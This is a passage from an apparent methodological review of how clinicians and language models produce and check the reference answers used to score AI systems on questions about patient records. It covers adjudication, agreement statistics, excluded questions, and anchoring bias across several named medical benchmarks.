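Clinicians' answers are useful as references because a reference made of note sentences rewards copying. Soni and Demner-Fushman tested a simple program that copied the note sentences most similar to the question until it reached the word limit. Scored against the note sentences and questions, it got 45.6 overall and beat every language model tested, the best of which got 42.2. It got only 38.2 when scored against the clinicians' answers, behind the best model's 42.3.

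In *Automated evaluation can distinguish the good and bad AI responses*, Soni and Demner-Fushman (2026) had medical students rate answers from 28 systems and compared the ratings with BERTScore, which measures similarity in meaning. When BERTScore used the clinicians' answers as the reference, its ranking of the systems correlated with the students' ranking on whether the answer addressed the question (0.56 on a scale from −1 to 1). When it used the note sentences instead, the correlation was negative.

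Similarity to the clinicians' answers also correlated with the ratings for use of general knowledge (0.48), as expected if the clinicians often used such knowledge themselves. Ratings of how well an answer used the note correlated best with how closely the answer's wording matched the note. Clinicians' answers are therefore a better standard than the note for judging whether an answer helps, but a worse one for judging whether it keeps to the record.

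### The 2026 edition

The second edition of ArchEHR-QA ran in early 2026 as part of CL4Health, a workshop on language technology for patients. According to CL4Health's call for participants, *ArchEHR-QA 2026*, the organizers replaced the single task with four, each with its own leaderboard. *Neural at ArchEHR-QA 2026* (Majeedi, Gajjala and colleagues, 2026) reports the top scores.

| Task | Test cases | Reference | Best score |
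|---|---|---|---|
| Restate the patient's post as a question of at most 15 words | 47 | Clinician's question | 31.2 |
| Pick the smallest set of note sentences that supports an answer | 47 | Sentences labeled essential | 63.7 |
| Write an answer of at most 75 words | 47 | Clinician's answer | 36.3 |
| Match each sentence of the clinician's answer to the note | 147 | Clinician's citations | 81.5 |

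The two writing tasks use averages of text-similarity measures and the other two use F1, so none of these scores is a percentage of questions answered correctly. The matching task gives systems the clinicians' answers, so the organizers scheduled its data release for February 16, the deadline for the answer-writing task.

*ArchEHR-QA* (Soni and Demner-Fushman, 2026), the dataset's current release, also splits every clinician's answer into separate sentences with their own citations. This makes unsupported sentences easy to find, but the matching task still treats the clinicians' citations as correct. For the aneurysm answer, a system would earn full marks by matching two of the five sentences to nothing and the backward claim about cardiac arrest to note sentence 3.

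The best text-similarity score for written answers barely rose between the two editions, from 35.9 in 2025 to 36.3 in 2026, while the best score for finding evidence rose from 58.8 to 63.7. Neither comparison is exact, because the test cases differ and the 2025 systems had to write and cite in one answer. The text scores also make it hard to tell systems apart. Llama 3.3, the organizers' 2025 baseline, scored 32.6 with no task-specific training or worked examples, only 3.7 points below the 2026 winner. The published tables don't include a score for a second clinician's answer, so they don't show how much higher a good answer could score when the reference is one clinician's 75-word answer.

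Majeedi and colleagues won the evidence task with GPT-4.1, a 2025 model from OpenAI, so the strongest models of late 2026 could probably score above 63.7. Many of the winning system's errors came from picking supplementary sentences as essential. Of the sentences it picked, 60.2% were essential and another 17.6% were supplementary, so supplementary sentences made up about 44% of its wrong picks. The human reviewers also had trouble with this distinction, and the most common edit in both rounds of their review was moving sentences from essential to supplementary.

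## Two independent readers and an adjudicator

In *Skill-guided agentic reasoning enables longitudinal synthesis of myeloma records at expert-level concordance*, Moll, Lübberstedt and colleagues (2026) had two cancer specialists answer every question separately, so that neither could influence the other, and a third specialist, the adjudicator, settle the differences. The patients, all from a university hospital in Munich, had multiple myeloma, a bone marrow cancer that doctors treat with one drug combination after another, often for years. An earlier version of the study, *Agentic clinical reasoning over longitudinal myeloma records*, came out in April 2026 with the same reference answers and slightly different scores.

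### From template to reference answer

A senior hematologist drafted the 48 question templates and revised them with the four oncologists who would later answer the questions. Twenty templates (Level 1), such as "Has the patient received dialysis?", need only one document. Another 18 (Level 2) need several documents or dates. The last ten (Level 3) require applying a medical rule to evidence from across the record, for example to decide whether a patient qualifies for a treatment.

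Each of the 100 patients got two questions from Level 1, two from Level 2 and one from Level 3, for 500 questions in all. A program shuffled the templates and assigned them in turn, so each came up about ten times. Nobody checked in advance whether a patient's record had the information needed to answer the question.

One Level 2 template asks when the patient received carfilzomib, a myeloma drug. The form has room for three intervals, each with a start date and either an end date or "ongoing." Suppose the program assigns this question to a patient whose last report is dated May 12, 2023. That date becomes the time anchor. Two of the four oncologists, chosen at random, read the record in the hospital's software. Neither sees the other's answer or any model output. If documents conflict, they follow the most recent one before the time anchor. If the record doesn't clearly support an answer,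 they tick a box to abstain.

One oncologist enters two courses of the drug, from March to July 2021 and from October 2022 onward. The other finds only the 2021 course. The adjudicator, a senior hematologist, sees both answers side by side, along with any documents and comments the oncologists attached. She or he can accept either answer or write a new one. A clinic note from October 2022 confirms the later course, so the reference answer has two intervals. A model that finds only the 2021 course would have a precision of 1 and a recall of 1/2, for an F1 score of 0.67.

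The rules cover every combination of answers and abstentions.

| What the oncologists did | What happened next | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the same answer | It became the reference without further review | 326 (65.2%) |
| Gave different answers | The adjudicator decided | 135 (27.0%) |
| One answered and one abstained | The adjudicator checked the record and decided | 8 (1.6%) |
| Both abstained | Excluded without review | 29 (5.8%) |
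| Left a case on which the adjudicator also abstained | Excluded | 2 (0.4%) |

Adjudication settled 143 questions (28.6%), and 31 (6.2%) were dropped. Nobody reviewed the answers the oncologists agreed on, so if both had missed the October note, the single interval would have become the reference answer.

### What the oncologists disagreed about

The adjudicator sorted the disagreements by type. The examples in the table are invented and apply each type to the carfilzomib question.

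| Type of disagreement | Example | Cases | Share of the 143 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equivalent answers | "03/21" and "March 2021" | 56 | 39.2% |
| Clinically insignificant | One end date is a few days off | 52 | 36.4% |
| Clinically significant | One oncologist misses a course that is still running | 12 | 8.4% |
| Ambiguous question or evidence | A letter plans a course that no later note confirms | 10 | 7.0% |
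| Different level of detail | One long interval, or two with a short break between them | 5 | 3.5% |
| One oncologist abstained | (not sorted further) | 8 | 5.6% |

The direct agreement rate of 65.2% understates how often the oncologists agreed, because it excludes 56 equivalent answers. Counting these raises agreement to 382 of 500 questions, or 76.4%. Only 12 disagreements, 2.4% of all questions, would have led to different treatment.

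The table also allows a rough estimate of how many errors the extra reading prevented. In the 64 clinically insignificant or significant cases, usually one oncologist was right and the other wrong. With only one oncologist per patient, the benchmark would have got the worse answer about half the time. About 32 of the 469 remaining references (7%) would then have been wrong, in addition to any errors that both oncologists made. About six of the 32 would have mattered for treatment.

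All of these counts depend on the judgment of one adjudicator, who had also drafted the templates and trained the oncologists. Moll and colleagues acknowledge that nobody reviewed the adjudicator's decisions. Another hematologist might have classified different disagreements as significant.

Agreement fell as the questions became more complex. The last column below comes from solving the kappa formula for chance agreement.

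| Level | Questions compared | Raw agreement | Kappa | Implied chance agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (one document) | 192 | 83.3% | 0.69 | 46% |
| 2 (several documents or dates) | 168 | 74.6% | 0.60 | 37% |
| 3 (a medical rule) | 83 | 61.4% | 0.57 | 10% |

Raw agreement dropped by 22 points from Level 1 to Level 3, but kappa dropped by only 0.12. Most Level 1 questions have a yes-or-no answer, so two people will often match by chance. Level 3 answers include scores, disease stages and names of therapies, which rarely match by chance, so kappa discounts the oncologists' matches less. Raw agreement is more useful to a doctor who wants to know how far to trust a Level 3 answer, because it shows that two myeloma specialists with the same record gave different answers nearly four times in ten.

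Two of the oncologists also answered 100 questions about 20 MIMIC patients. They agreed on 75.0% of the Level 1 questions, but their kappa was only 0.34. Moll and colleagues attribute the low kappa to the large share of negative answers (72.5%), an instance of the kappa paradox. That is only part of the explanation, because raw agreement was also lower than the 83.3% in Munich. Even with Munich's chance agreement of 46%, 75% agreement would have given a kappa of only 0.54.

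### The questions without a reference answer

Of the 31 excluded questions, 21 were from Level 2 and ten from Level 3, so exclusion removed about a tenth of the harder questions and none of the easy ones in Level 1. The next table shows each system's score on the 469 remaining questions and what that score would be if the 31 were included and counted as wrong. List answers earn partial credit through F1. All the systems use gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model that could run inside the hospital, because privacy rules prevented the use of proprietary models on the records.

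| System | Score on 469 | Score on 500, excluded questions wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Searches the record once | 71.5% | 67.1% |
| Searches repeatedly | 75.7% | 71.0% |
| Reads as much of the record as fits | 75.8% | 71.1% |
| Searches repeatedly, with written clinical instructions | 79.0% | 74.1% |
| Agent that plans its searches, with the same instructions | 80.1% | 75.1% |

In the April version, the agent scored 79.6%, which would fall to 74.7%. The ranking stays the same because every score shrinks by the same 6.2%. The agent's lead of 1.1 points over the system with the same instructions is too small to be statistically significant in either case. (The agent did clearly better on the longest records, but that group has only ten patients.)

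Comparisons between sets of patients are less reliable. The agent scored 84.9% on MIMIC and 80.1% in Munich, which suggests that it worked well at a new hospital and in a new language. But 11 of the 100 MIMIC questions were excluded. If excluded questions count as wrong, the scores are 75.6% on MIMIC and 75.1% in Munich.

These adjusted scores are lower limits because they assume the agent failed on every excluded question. If it had responded correctly to all 31 excluded Munich questions, it would have scored 81.3%. For most of them, the correct response is presumably that the record doesn't contain a clear answer.

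Excluding such questions is reasonable if the aim is to rank systems, because a model can't fairly be marked against an answer that two specialists were unable to give. But the exclusion is a problem for a hospital that wants to know how a system will behave, because a doctor who asks about carfilzomib doesn't know beforehand whether the record holds the answer. A system that invents a start date when the record doesn't contain one has made a dangerous error, and the exclusion rule leaves that error out of its score.

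The rule also treats similar gaps in the record differently. The question of whether a patient is receiving lenalidomide, another myeloma drug, allows the answer "not documented", so that can become the reference answer when the record has no entry. The template for disease stage has no such option. If the necessary blood tests are missing, both oncologists should abstain, and the question is dropped.

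It would be better if the adjudicator checked the 29 questions on which both oncologists abstained, and kept those confirmed to be unanswerable from the record, with "the record does not say" as the reference answer. The check is needed because abstentions can be mistaken, as in eight cases where only one oncologist abstained and the adjudicator settled on an answer.

Questions of this kind should still be scored separately, as a study of stroke patients shows. *Multilingual Evidence-Based Question-Answering for Stroke Discharge Summaries* (Lanz, Datseris and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,596 summaries in six languages and the 238 questions on a stroke registry's form. For 64% of the answers, no text in the summary supports what the clinician entered, which may be a default value or an inference. The researchers kept these questions in the test.

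| System | All questions | Supporting text exists | No supporting text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lanz and colleagues' trained system | 88.5% | 77.2% | 94.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b without extra training | 79.0% | 75.3% | 81.1% |

Including questions without evidence raised the trained system's score by 11 points. It also widened that system's lead over gpt-oss-120b from 1.9 points, on questions that the summary can answer, to 9.5 points overall. The trained system had seen completed forms from the same registry, so it could have learned which default values clinicians usually enter. Knowing those defaults would help it fill in the form but wouldn't be evidence that it reads better.

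### One reader and a small overlap

Having two specialists read every record is expensive, and many projects use only one. Lanz and colleagues had a single clinician annotate each summary and measured agreement on ten summaries that two clinicians annotated independently. The two clinicians had 443 answered questions in common and gave the same final answer to 92.1% of them.

That figure is far higher than the 65.2% in the myeloma study, but it excludes another 139 questions that one clinician answered and the other skipped. Clinicians could skip questions they considered irrelevant to the patient. If those 139 count as disagreements, the two clinicians agreed on about 408 of 582 questions, or 70%. Skipped questions never enter the benchmark, so the questions a model has to answer about a patient depend partly on who read the summary.

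Ten summaries are also only 0.6% of the total and are spread over several languages, so the sample can't give a dependable figure for any one language. It also can't reveal mistakes that both readers make. For example, the registry's form asks for cholesterol in mmol/L, but most hospitals report it in mg/dL. Bulgarian summaries already use mmol/L, but only 46% of the Polish annotators converted the values, and nobody did in the other languages. A cholesterol level of 200 mg/dL is about 5.2 mmol/L, so two clinicians who both copied "200" would count as agreeing on an answer nearly 40 times too high.

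An overlap sample also measures the problem without fixing it. In the myeloma study, the extra reading replaced wrong answers throughout the benchmark, whereas Lanz and colleagues' sample left the other 1,586 summaries unchanged. An audit has the same limit. *ObGynLongBench* uses the physicians' review of 100 reference answers to estimate that fewer than 5% of its 1,500 answers are clearly wrong. That could still mean up to 75 wrong answers, and nobody knows which ones they are.

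Error rates for a single reader vary widely. *Comparing Medical Record Abstraction (MRA) Error Rates in an Observational Study* looked at research in which staff copy information from patient records into a database. It found error rates of 0.7% to 28% in earlier work (70 to 2,784 errors per 10,000 fields), and 1.0% to 2.6% in a project with formal training and continuous checks. The projects differed in other ways too, so training may not explain the whole difference, but a well-trained single reader can evidently be accurate on simple fields.

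The oncologists disagreed on 17% of the Level 1 myeloma questions they compared and 39% of the Level 3 questions. These figures suggest that a team that can't use two readers throughout would catch more errors by using them for the hardest questions than by having them reread a few randomly chosen records.

### Ways to settle a disagreement

Referring disputes to a senior colleague adds little work when the first two readers usually agree. In the myeloma study, the adjudicator had to look at only 145 of the 500 questions. Cahoon and colleagues similarly used a third clinician to settle disputes over whether a question was relevant or naturally phrased.

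It is less clear that the senior colleague will be right. *The impact of inconsistent human annotations on AI driven clinical decision making* concludes from intensive-care consultants' labels that seniority doesn't guarantee accuracy, but its evidence is indirect. The dataset didn't identify the senior consultants, so the researchers compared how well models built on different consultants' labels performed inside and outside the original hospital. The correlation between the two was 0.51, which suggests that labels that work well in one hospital may work less well in another, but this comparison doesn't test whether senior consultants label more accurately.

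Adjudicators can also disagree with each other. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) studied factual errors in chatbots' answers to medical questions that involved no patient record. When two medical experts adjudicated the same disputed passage, they agreed 81% of the time. Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected measure similar to kappa, was only 0.05, partly because the experts judged most passages wrong.

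Another risk is that the adjudicator follows the earlier readers. In *Five Multimodal AI Configurations Versus Anaesthesiologists for Pecto-Intercostal Block Classification*, a study of images from heart-surgery patients, a senior expert's decision matched the majority of three other experts in all 115 treated cases, including 45 in which one of the three had dissented. The senior expert had seen their votes, so the match may partly reflect deference, as may the agreement on ArchEHR-QA's sentence labels. The myeloma adjudicator also saw the oncologists' answers, but there were only two oncologists, so there was no majority to follow.

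An adjudicator who sees less evidence than the two readers is no improvement on them. In *Staging and Grading Advanced Periodontitis with Large Language Models*, two gum-disease specialists disagreed on 12 cases and settled five by discussion. A third decided the other seven from written summaries, without the charts and X-rays the first two had used. In the myeloma study, the adjudicator could open the full record.

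Discussion lets readers point out documents that others missed, but it can also increase agreement without making readers more confident. In *Optimizing the use of expert panel reference diagnoses in diagnostic studies*, three experts diagnosed 11 patients with suspected brain disease. Their agreement rose from 52% to 94% after a meeting, but their average confidence, 85% beforehand, did not increase. *LiveClin* (2026), a benchmark built from clinical cases, sends each disputed label back to the original physician until that physician and an inspector agree. Because this process always ends in agreement, only the first round, which settled 91.4% of cases, shows how often they differed. Teams that use discussion should keep the answers readers gave beforehand.

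Majority voting avoids pressure from colleagues if the voters work separately, but it needs at least three opinions on a disputed item. In *VeriFact*, Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025) had three clinicians check each of 13,290 statements against the records of 100 MIMIC patients. They used the majority verdict and adjudicated where necessary. The work took 1,618 hours, or about two and a half minutes per judgment.

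Pairs of clinicians agreed on 88.5% of the simplest statements, which came from summaries written by a model. But when at least one clinician judged a statement "not supported," agreement was only 31% to 34%, depending on the type of statement. Two-to-one splits would produce a figure near 33%, because only one of the three possible pairs agrees. Under majority rule, a clinician who alone calls a statement unsupported is outvoted, even though that clinician may be the only one who found the note that contradicts it.

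Voting takes less grading if a third person is used only to break ties. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), two physicians graded most items, and another physician independently graded any item without a majority. The tiebreaker can't be swayed by the first two but also can't use the evidence they found.

All of these methods look mainly at disputed items, so they miss errors that all the readers share. Cecil and Freedman therefore had OpenAI's GPT-5 search for errors, and it flagged 389 passages that human readers had not disputed. Across all the passages GPT-5 flagged, medical experts agreed with it about nine times in ten, though they could read its comments before deciding, which may have swayed them in some cases. Shared errors also occur in patient records, where a later review of the myeloma agent's divergent answers found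 11 wrong references.

Researchers can also keep every reader's answer. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) recommends collecting several expert answers and reporting a model's score separately for each level of expert agreement. For the myeloma benchmark, that could mean one score for the 326 questions with direct agreement and another for the 143 that needed adjudication. Separate scores would show how much of a system's overall score depends on the adjudicator. A lower score on the 143 wouldn't prove that their reference answers are worse, because questions that divide oncologists are probably harder for models too.

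*STABLEVAL* (Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues, 2026) estimates each annotator's typical errors, then gives answers partial credit according to how likely they are to be correct. Its rankings of AI systems were more stable than majority-vote rankings when annotators differed in reliability. However, such methods infer reliability largely from agreement, so clinicians who all forget to convert cholesterol units would look reliable.

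*Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023) notes that simple majority voting is often hard to beat, even with more complex methods. For questions about a patient's record, though, an adjudicator who reads the documents has an advantage over any vote, because one reader who has found the note about the October 2022 course should outweigh any number who missed it. That advantage disappears when no document can settle the question. In one Level 3 template, the question is whether the cancer's progression or the treatment's toxicity currently poses the greater risk to the patient. If two oncologists who have read the same record disagree, keeping both answers is more informative than asking a third to choose.

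## Reference answers drafted by software and checked by clinicians

Several benchmarks reduce the cost of expert answers by having software draft the questions and answers and having clinicians only check them. A draft can list the note passages that support it, and looking up five passages is much quicker than searching 400 notes. But the list doesn't help a reviewer notice a fact that the draft left out.

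*EHRNoteQA*, an early example, sampled 1,000 MIMIC-IV patients and gave each patient's discharge summaries to OpenAI's GPT-4, which wrote a question, a correct answer and four wrong options. Three clinicians reviewed the drafts and removed 38 questions that were clinically unimportant or that no doctor would ask in that form. They reworded 206 of the remaining 962 questions and changed 338 of the answers (35%). Some of the answer changes corrected errors, while others only fitted the answer to a reworded question, and the published count doesn't separate the two.

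GPT-4 then took the test it had drafted, and it also did the grading. On patients with shorter records, it chose the correct option for 97.2% of questions, the best result among 27 models. Part of its lead may come from having written the questions, since a model that writes a question about a passage has already found that passage. The researchers compared the benchmark's scores for 19 models with clinicians' scores and found an average correlation of 0.78. They left out all three GPT models because other benchmarks in the comparison had no scores for them, so this check doesn't test whether GPT-4 benefited from writing the questions.

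### How BRIE drafts an answer

The pancreatitis item comes from BRIE (Benchmark for Retrieving Information in EHRs), a benchmark by Cahoon and colleagues. They had Gemini 2.5 Pro write the drafts in several steps, partly because clinicians have too little time to write a large benchmark. They also wanted to be able to repeat the procedure on new patients once models had trained on the old questions.

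Gemini first reads the notes written before the admission note, in pieces of 20,000 characters, and rewrites them as dated facts, each containing one claim. If a note of May 20, 2022 mentions an admission for pancreatitis "last week," the fact is dated May 13. If the text gives no date for an event, the fact gets the note's date.

Gemini then removes duplicates. It is instructed to delete a fact that restates another in different words, but to keep both when two facts contradict each other or differ only in date. In a sample of 25 patients, these two steps cut the average record from about 100,000 tokens to 33,000. Four patients' lists were still too long for Gemini to read at once, so the researchers dropped facts about hospital stays unless those facts also appeared in a discharge summary.

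Next, Gemini receives the list of facts and the admission note and drafts 15 questions per patient. The note shows what matters on the day of admission, but the answers may use only facts from the list, and Gemini must copy the supporting facts word for word. Some questions need one event from the last two years, some need an older event, and others combine several events. Finally, Gemini picks ten questions, favoring those that are relevant to the admission, clearly answerable and varied in topic.

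This procedure makes it easy to trace an answer back to the notes, but it can introduce errors. If clinicians copy an undated line about an attack of pancreatitis from note to note, each copy takes the date of its note. The instructions for removing duplicates preserve facts with different dates, so one attack could look like several. If Gemini overlooks an admission in the first step, no later step can add it to a reference answer.

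Gemini's first versions of the questions were often more detailed than anything a doctor would ask, so it also wrote a more natural version of each. The models under test are given the natural version, but the reference answer still covers the detailed one. For example, a question about the dates, causes and lipase results of earlier pancreatitis attacks might become "Any history of pancreatitis?" A model that gives only the dates and causes has answered the shorter question reasonably well, but it would score lower on recall for omitting the lipase results.

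Gemini 2.5 Pro, which drafted the reference answers, was also one of the nine models tested. Drafting them did not put it first, since Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had higher fact recall when both models worked from the most recent notes. It may still have raised Gemini's score if Gemini's answers tend to include the same details as its drafts.

### What the physicians accepted

Fifteen physicians checked the drafts, with two reviewing each item independently. They could open the patient's full chart. The results cover 675 items about 68 patients.

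| What the physicians judged | Share that met the standard |
|---|---|
| Question is consistent with the chart | 97.8% |
| Question is clinically relevant | 83.7% |
| Question is naturally phrased | 73.3% |
| Answer contains only relevant information | 94.2% |
| Answer is consistent with the chart | 92.0% |
| Answer is complete | 89.8% |
| Listed facts support the answer | 88.0% |

The questions had more problems than the answers. About one in six was not clinically relevant, even though Gemini had the admission note and had already discarded five of its 15 draft questions for each patient. Phrasing is easier to fix than relevance, and reviewers could supply their own wording.

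The 89.8% completeness figure must include answers that one of the two physicians called incomplete. The physicians disagreed about completeness on 116 of the 675 items (17%), so both can have judged at most 82.8% of the answers complete.

The reviewers may have agreed on which answers were incomplete only slightly more often than expected by chance. If 89.8% is the share of all individual verdicts that were "complete", they would agree on 81.7% of items by chance. They actually agreed on 82.8%, which gives a rough kappa of 0.06 and would mean that a verdict of "incomplete" depended almost entirely on who was reading. If 89.8% is instead the share of answers that at least one reviewer called complete, kappa is about 0.44.

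Disagreements were less common on the other two checks, with 41 about whether the answer was consistent with the chart and 32 about whether it contained irrelevant information. Cahoon and colleagues reviewed a random sample of 50 items with a disputed answer and concluded that most of the disputes came from preferences about the level of detail and were unlikely to affect a patient's care.

### When one approval is enough

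A third physician settled disputes about whether a question was relevant. For the answers, the researchers used a more lenient rule and kept an item if at least one of its two reviewers found nothing missing, false or irrelevant in the answer.

| Filter | Items left |
|---|---|
| All drafts | 750 |
| Two complete reviews | 675 |
| Question consistent with the chart | 660 |
| Question clinically relevant | 550 |
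| At least one reviewer accepted the answer | 508 |
| Both reviewers accepted the answer (not applied) | 308 |

BRIE is the set of 508. For 200 of these items, or 39%, one of the two physicians who checked the reference answer did not accept it. (The disputes listed above add up to only 189, so either the counts are slightly off or some reviewers rejected answers on other grounds.)

The case for the rule is that a stricter one would discard good questions over matters of taste. If the sample of 50 is representative, most of the 200 disputed answers are acceptable. A stricter rule would probably also make the benchmark easier by removing more of the long answers, which give reviewers more to disagree about.

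However, the rule also lets through many wrong answers. Suppose each physician rejects 70% of wrong answers and 10% of correct ones, and their mistakes are independent. The next table compares three rules. In the last, another physician with the same error rates settles any disagreement.

| Rule | Flawed answers kept | Sound answers discarded |
|---|---|---|
| One approval is enough | 51% | 1% |
| Both must approve | 9% | 19% |
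| A third physician settles splits | 22% | 3% |

If one approval is enough to keep an answer, a flawed answer is removed only when both physicians catch the flaw, which happens 0.7 × 0.7 = 49% of the time. Adding a third physician would remove more than half of the remaining flawed answers and discard few sound ones. For BRIE, this would have added 200 reviews to the 1,350 already done.

The 41 disputes about consistency with the chart most warranted a third opinion. In each, one physician thought the answer contained something the chart did not support, and a third physician could usually settle that by checking the chart. Disputes about detail are harder to settle because both physicians may be right, as with the different answers to MedAlign's statin question. Reporting scores separately for the 308 items that both reviewers accepted would show whether the disputed answers affect the results.

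### ClinicalBench: more than half of the references defective

BRIE's physicians reviewed every item before any model was tested. For *ClinicalBench* (Stinard, 2026), most of the checking came after testing. Its 400 questions about 43 MIMIC-IV patients test whether a system can distinguish, for example, "has pneumonia" from "no evidence of pneumonia," "possible pneumonia" or a relative's pneumonia.

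A language model wrote the reference answers from the output of a rule-based text classifier. The classifier uses 122 trigger phrases, such as "denies" and "history of," to label each mention of a condition as, for example, present, absent, possible or historical. No physician reviewed the first version of the answers. After a pilot review of 30 questions, Stinard corrected 54 answers, and all the published scores use the resulting second version.

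Stinard, an emergency physician, then audited 120 of the questions. Each question had two model answers, and Stinard rated the reference answer once alongside each of them. The reference was less than fully correct in 56% of the ratings, including 29.5% in which it was wrong. The reference had a problem in 78 of the 120 questions (65%). The difference between the two percentages suggests that Stinard sometimes gave the same reference two different ratings, only one of which was fully correct.

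Two outside physicians rated the references for 50 questions and found 61% to 64% of them defective. According to an appendix, one of the physicians rated only 31 of 100 references fully correct, which would make 69% defective, so the lower range may be based on a narrower definition of a defect.

| Type of error | Example | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Misread label | "History of heart failure" becomes "heart failure is resolved" | 28 |
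| Opposite of the chart | The reference denies swelling that the examination found in both legs | 16 |
| Not a clinical finding | A urinary catheter counts as a diagnosis | 11 |
| Wrong medication lists | Drugs given during the stay count as discharge prescriptions | 10 |
| Invented order of events | One condition comes "before" another, but the chart gives no order | 8 |

These types cover 73 of the 78 problem questions. The most common error comes from the way doctors use "history of". "History of heart failure" usually means that the patient has chronic heart failure, whereas "history of pneumonia" usually means a past infection. To interpret the phrase correctly, a program needs information about which diseases are chronic.

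A separate test suggests that this error arises after classification, although Stinard attributes it to the classifier. On 189 individual mentions, the classifier matched Stinard's own label 89.4% of the time and found all 28 mentions that Stinard considered historical. The labeling scheme defines "historical" as previously true but not necessarily current, which fits "history of heart failure." The error occurs when "not necessarily current" becomes "resolved" in the reference answer. Testing only the classifier would not have revealed this problem.

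The share of defective reference answers varied widely by question type. All the answers about medication changes between admissions were defective, as were 63% of those about past conditions and 30% of those about family history. A benchmark's overall error rate can therefore hide a category in which the scores are almost meaningless.

The model's answer was right 59% of the time when the reference was wrong, and 46% of the time when the reference was right. The model gave half of its answers without seeing any of the patient's record, so neither figure measures how well it reads records. The gap is more likely to come from questions about past conditions, which had many faulty references and were also the ones the full system answered best, than from bad references helping the model. A wrong reference can still cause a correct answer to fail, for example when the reference lists heart failure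 as resolved and the model correctly calls it chronic.

Stinard designed the benchmark, built the retrieval system it was meant to test, generated and corrected the references, and carried out the first audit, roles that would normally be separate. Stinard also founded a company that is exploring uses of the technology. Someone in that position could gain from blaming disappointing scores on bad references. But the outside physicians, one of whom had no earlier connection with Stinard, found more defects, so the 56% is unlikely to be an exaggeration.

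The public version still contains the errors because Stinard chose to keep the second version as the test set and save the corrections for a later release. Eight answers in the test set attribute a relative's disease to the patient. One of them describes a family member's breast cancer as the patient's own current condition.

BRIE's physicians found 92.0% of answers consistent with the chart, while Stinard rated 44% of ClinicalBench's references fully correct. These standards differ because an answer can be consistent with the chart but incomplete. ClinicalBench also concentrates on wording that is easy to misread, so BRIE's better result may be due as much to easier questions as to a better drafting method.

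### What a sample of 100 can establish

*ObGynLongBench* takes its answers from its decision rules. Each rule has several branches, such as "repeat the test" or "plan delivery." An AI agent reads the patient's record up to the decision and picks the branch that fits. Another model then drafts a multiple-choice question, with the correct option determined by that branch. More AI agents check that the case fits the rule and that the record contains the evidence.

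Clinicians were involved only at the end, when the three residents, who had not helped build the benchmark, audited 100 randomly chosen items. They saw the designated answer and the full record up to the decision. By majority vote, they judged 96 answers correct, one incorrect and three uncertain. All three gave the same verdict on 90 items. They also found 98 of the questions clear and clinically meaningful.

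The sample narrowly supports the researchers' estimate that fewer than 5% of the 1,500 answers are clearly wrong. If 4.7% were wrong, a random sample of 100 would contain at most one wrong answer about 5% of the time. This calculation counts the three uncertain answers as correct. If all four doubtful answers are wrong, the 95% confidence interval for the error rate across the whole benchmark runs from about 1% to 10%, or roughly 15 to 150 answers.

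A random sample gives poor evidence about any one part of the benchmark, even when it gives a good estimate of the overall error rate. The questions cover 16 subspecialties, so the sample has about six from each. If all six answers about high blood pressure in pregnancy were correct, for example, the error rate for that topic could still be one in five, because at that rate six answers in a row would be correct 0.8⁶ = 26% of the time.

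Using rules can also produce errors in groups. If a model extracts a rule incorrectly from a guideline, every question built on the affected branch has the wrong answer. Suppose one faulty rule produced 15 of the 1,500 answers. A random sample of 100 would miss all 15 about 36% of the time. Specialists could review more efficiently by checking each rule once and then sampling the agents' matches of patients to rules. The benchmark links every question to its rule, so a reviewer who finds one wrong answer can at least look up the others based on the same rule.

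### Reviewers who see the draft first

In all of these checks, the clinicians saw an answer before forming their own. That makes reviewers more likely to keep it, as with ArchEHR-QA's sentence labels. Psychologists call this anchoring. A reviewer in a hurry may also look up only the passages the draft cites. Either problem would make a draft look better than it is.

The effect is most worrying when the model being tested also wrote the draft. *Evaluating Large Language Models in extracting cognitive exam dates and scores* (Zhang, Jethani and colleagues, 2024) tested ChatGPT, running GPT-4, and Meta's LlaMA-2 on clinical notes that mention two dementia assessments, the Mini-Mental State Examination (MMSE) and the Clinical Dementia Rating. ChatGPT listed the scores and dates in each of 722 notes. Medically trained reviewers corrected these lists, which then became the reference answers for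 scoring both models.

Every error the reviewer overlooks in ChatGPT's draft raises ChatGPT's benchmark score, and some also lower LlaMA-2's. Suppose a note contains an MMSE score of 24 from March and another of 21 from November, and the draft lists only the first. If the reviewer doesn't notice, the reference answer will omit the November score. ChatGPT then gets full marks for an incomplete list, and LlaMA-2 loses marks if it finds both.

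ChatGPT's MMSE list matched the reference exactly for 83% of the notes, compared with 66.4% for LlaMA-2. Anchoring probably doesn't explain the whole gap. On the notes that two people reviewed, LlaMA-2 made up MMSE results in 27 cases and ChatGPT in three, and an invented score is easy to spot. LlaMA-2 also received only the first 3,696 tokens of its input. ChatGPT was very likely better, but the size of the gap is less certain.

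The agreement figures are what anchoring would produce. Two reviewers' lists of MMSE scores had a kappa of 0.84. When Zhang and colleagues added ChatGPT as a third rater, kappa rose to 0.94, which means ChatGPT's lists agreed with the reviewers' lists more than those lists agreed with each other. The same happened in most of their other comparisons.

One would expect the reviewers to agree more with ChatGPT than with each other, as they did, if each started from ChatGPT's list and made a few changes. If two reviewers each change a different 5% of the entries, each still matches ChatGPT on 95%, but they match each other on only 90%. But independent reviewers could produce the same pattern if ChatGPT was very accurate and each reviewer made a few mistakes. The kappa values can't distinguish between these explanations, because no reviewer made a list without seeing ChatGPT's.

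Reviewers do reject answers they are shown. The physicians who audited ClinicalBench could see its reference answers and found errors in more than half. Many of those errors were obvious, such as a catheter listed as a diagnosis. Anchoring is more likely to make reviewers accept a plausible answer that omits one hospital admission, because nothing in the answer itself looks wrong.

The disagreements between reviewers fit this idea. On the 309 notes with two reviewers in Zhang and colleagues' study, the reviewers disagreed nine times about whether ChatGPT's MMSE list was correct and 40 times about whether it was complete. BRIE's reviewers also disagreed almost three times as often about completeness as about consistency with the chart. In BRIE, much of this may come from different preferences about detail. Preferences are a less likely explanation for a list of test scores, where reviewers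 would usually disagree because one found a score the other had missed.

A team could measure anchoring directly by randomly assigning clinicians either to correct a draft or to answer the same question without one. A third clinician who doesn't know how each answer was written would then compare both with the record. If the clinicians working without a draft include facts that the others leave out, the difference shows how much the drafts reduced completeness.

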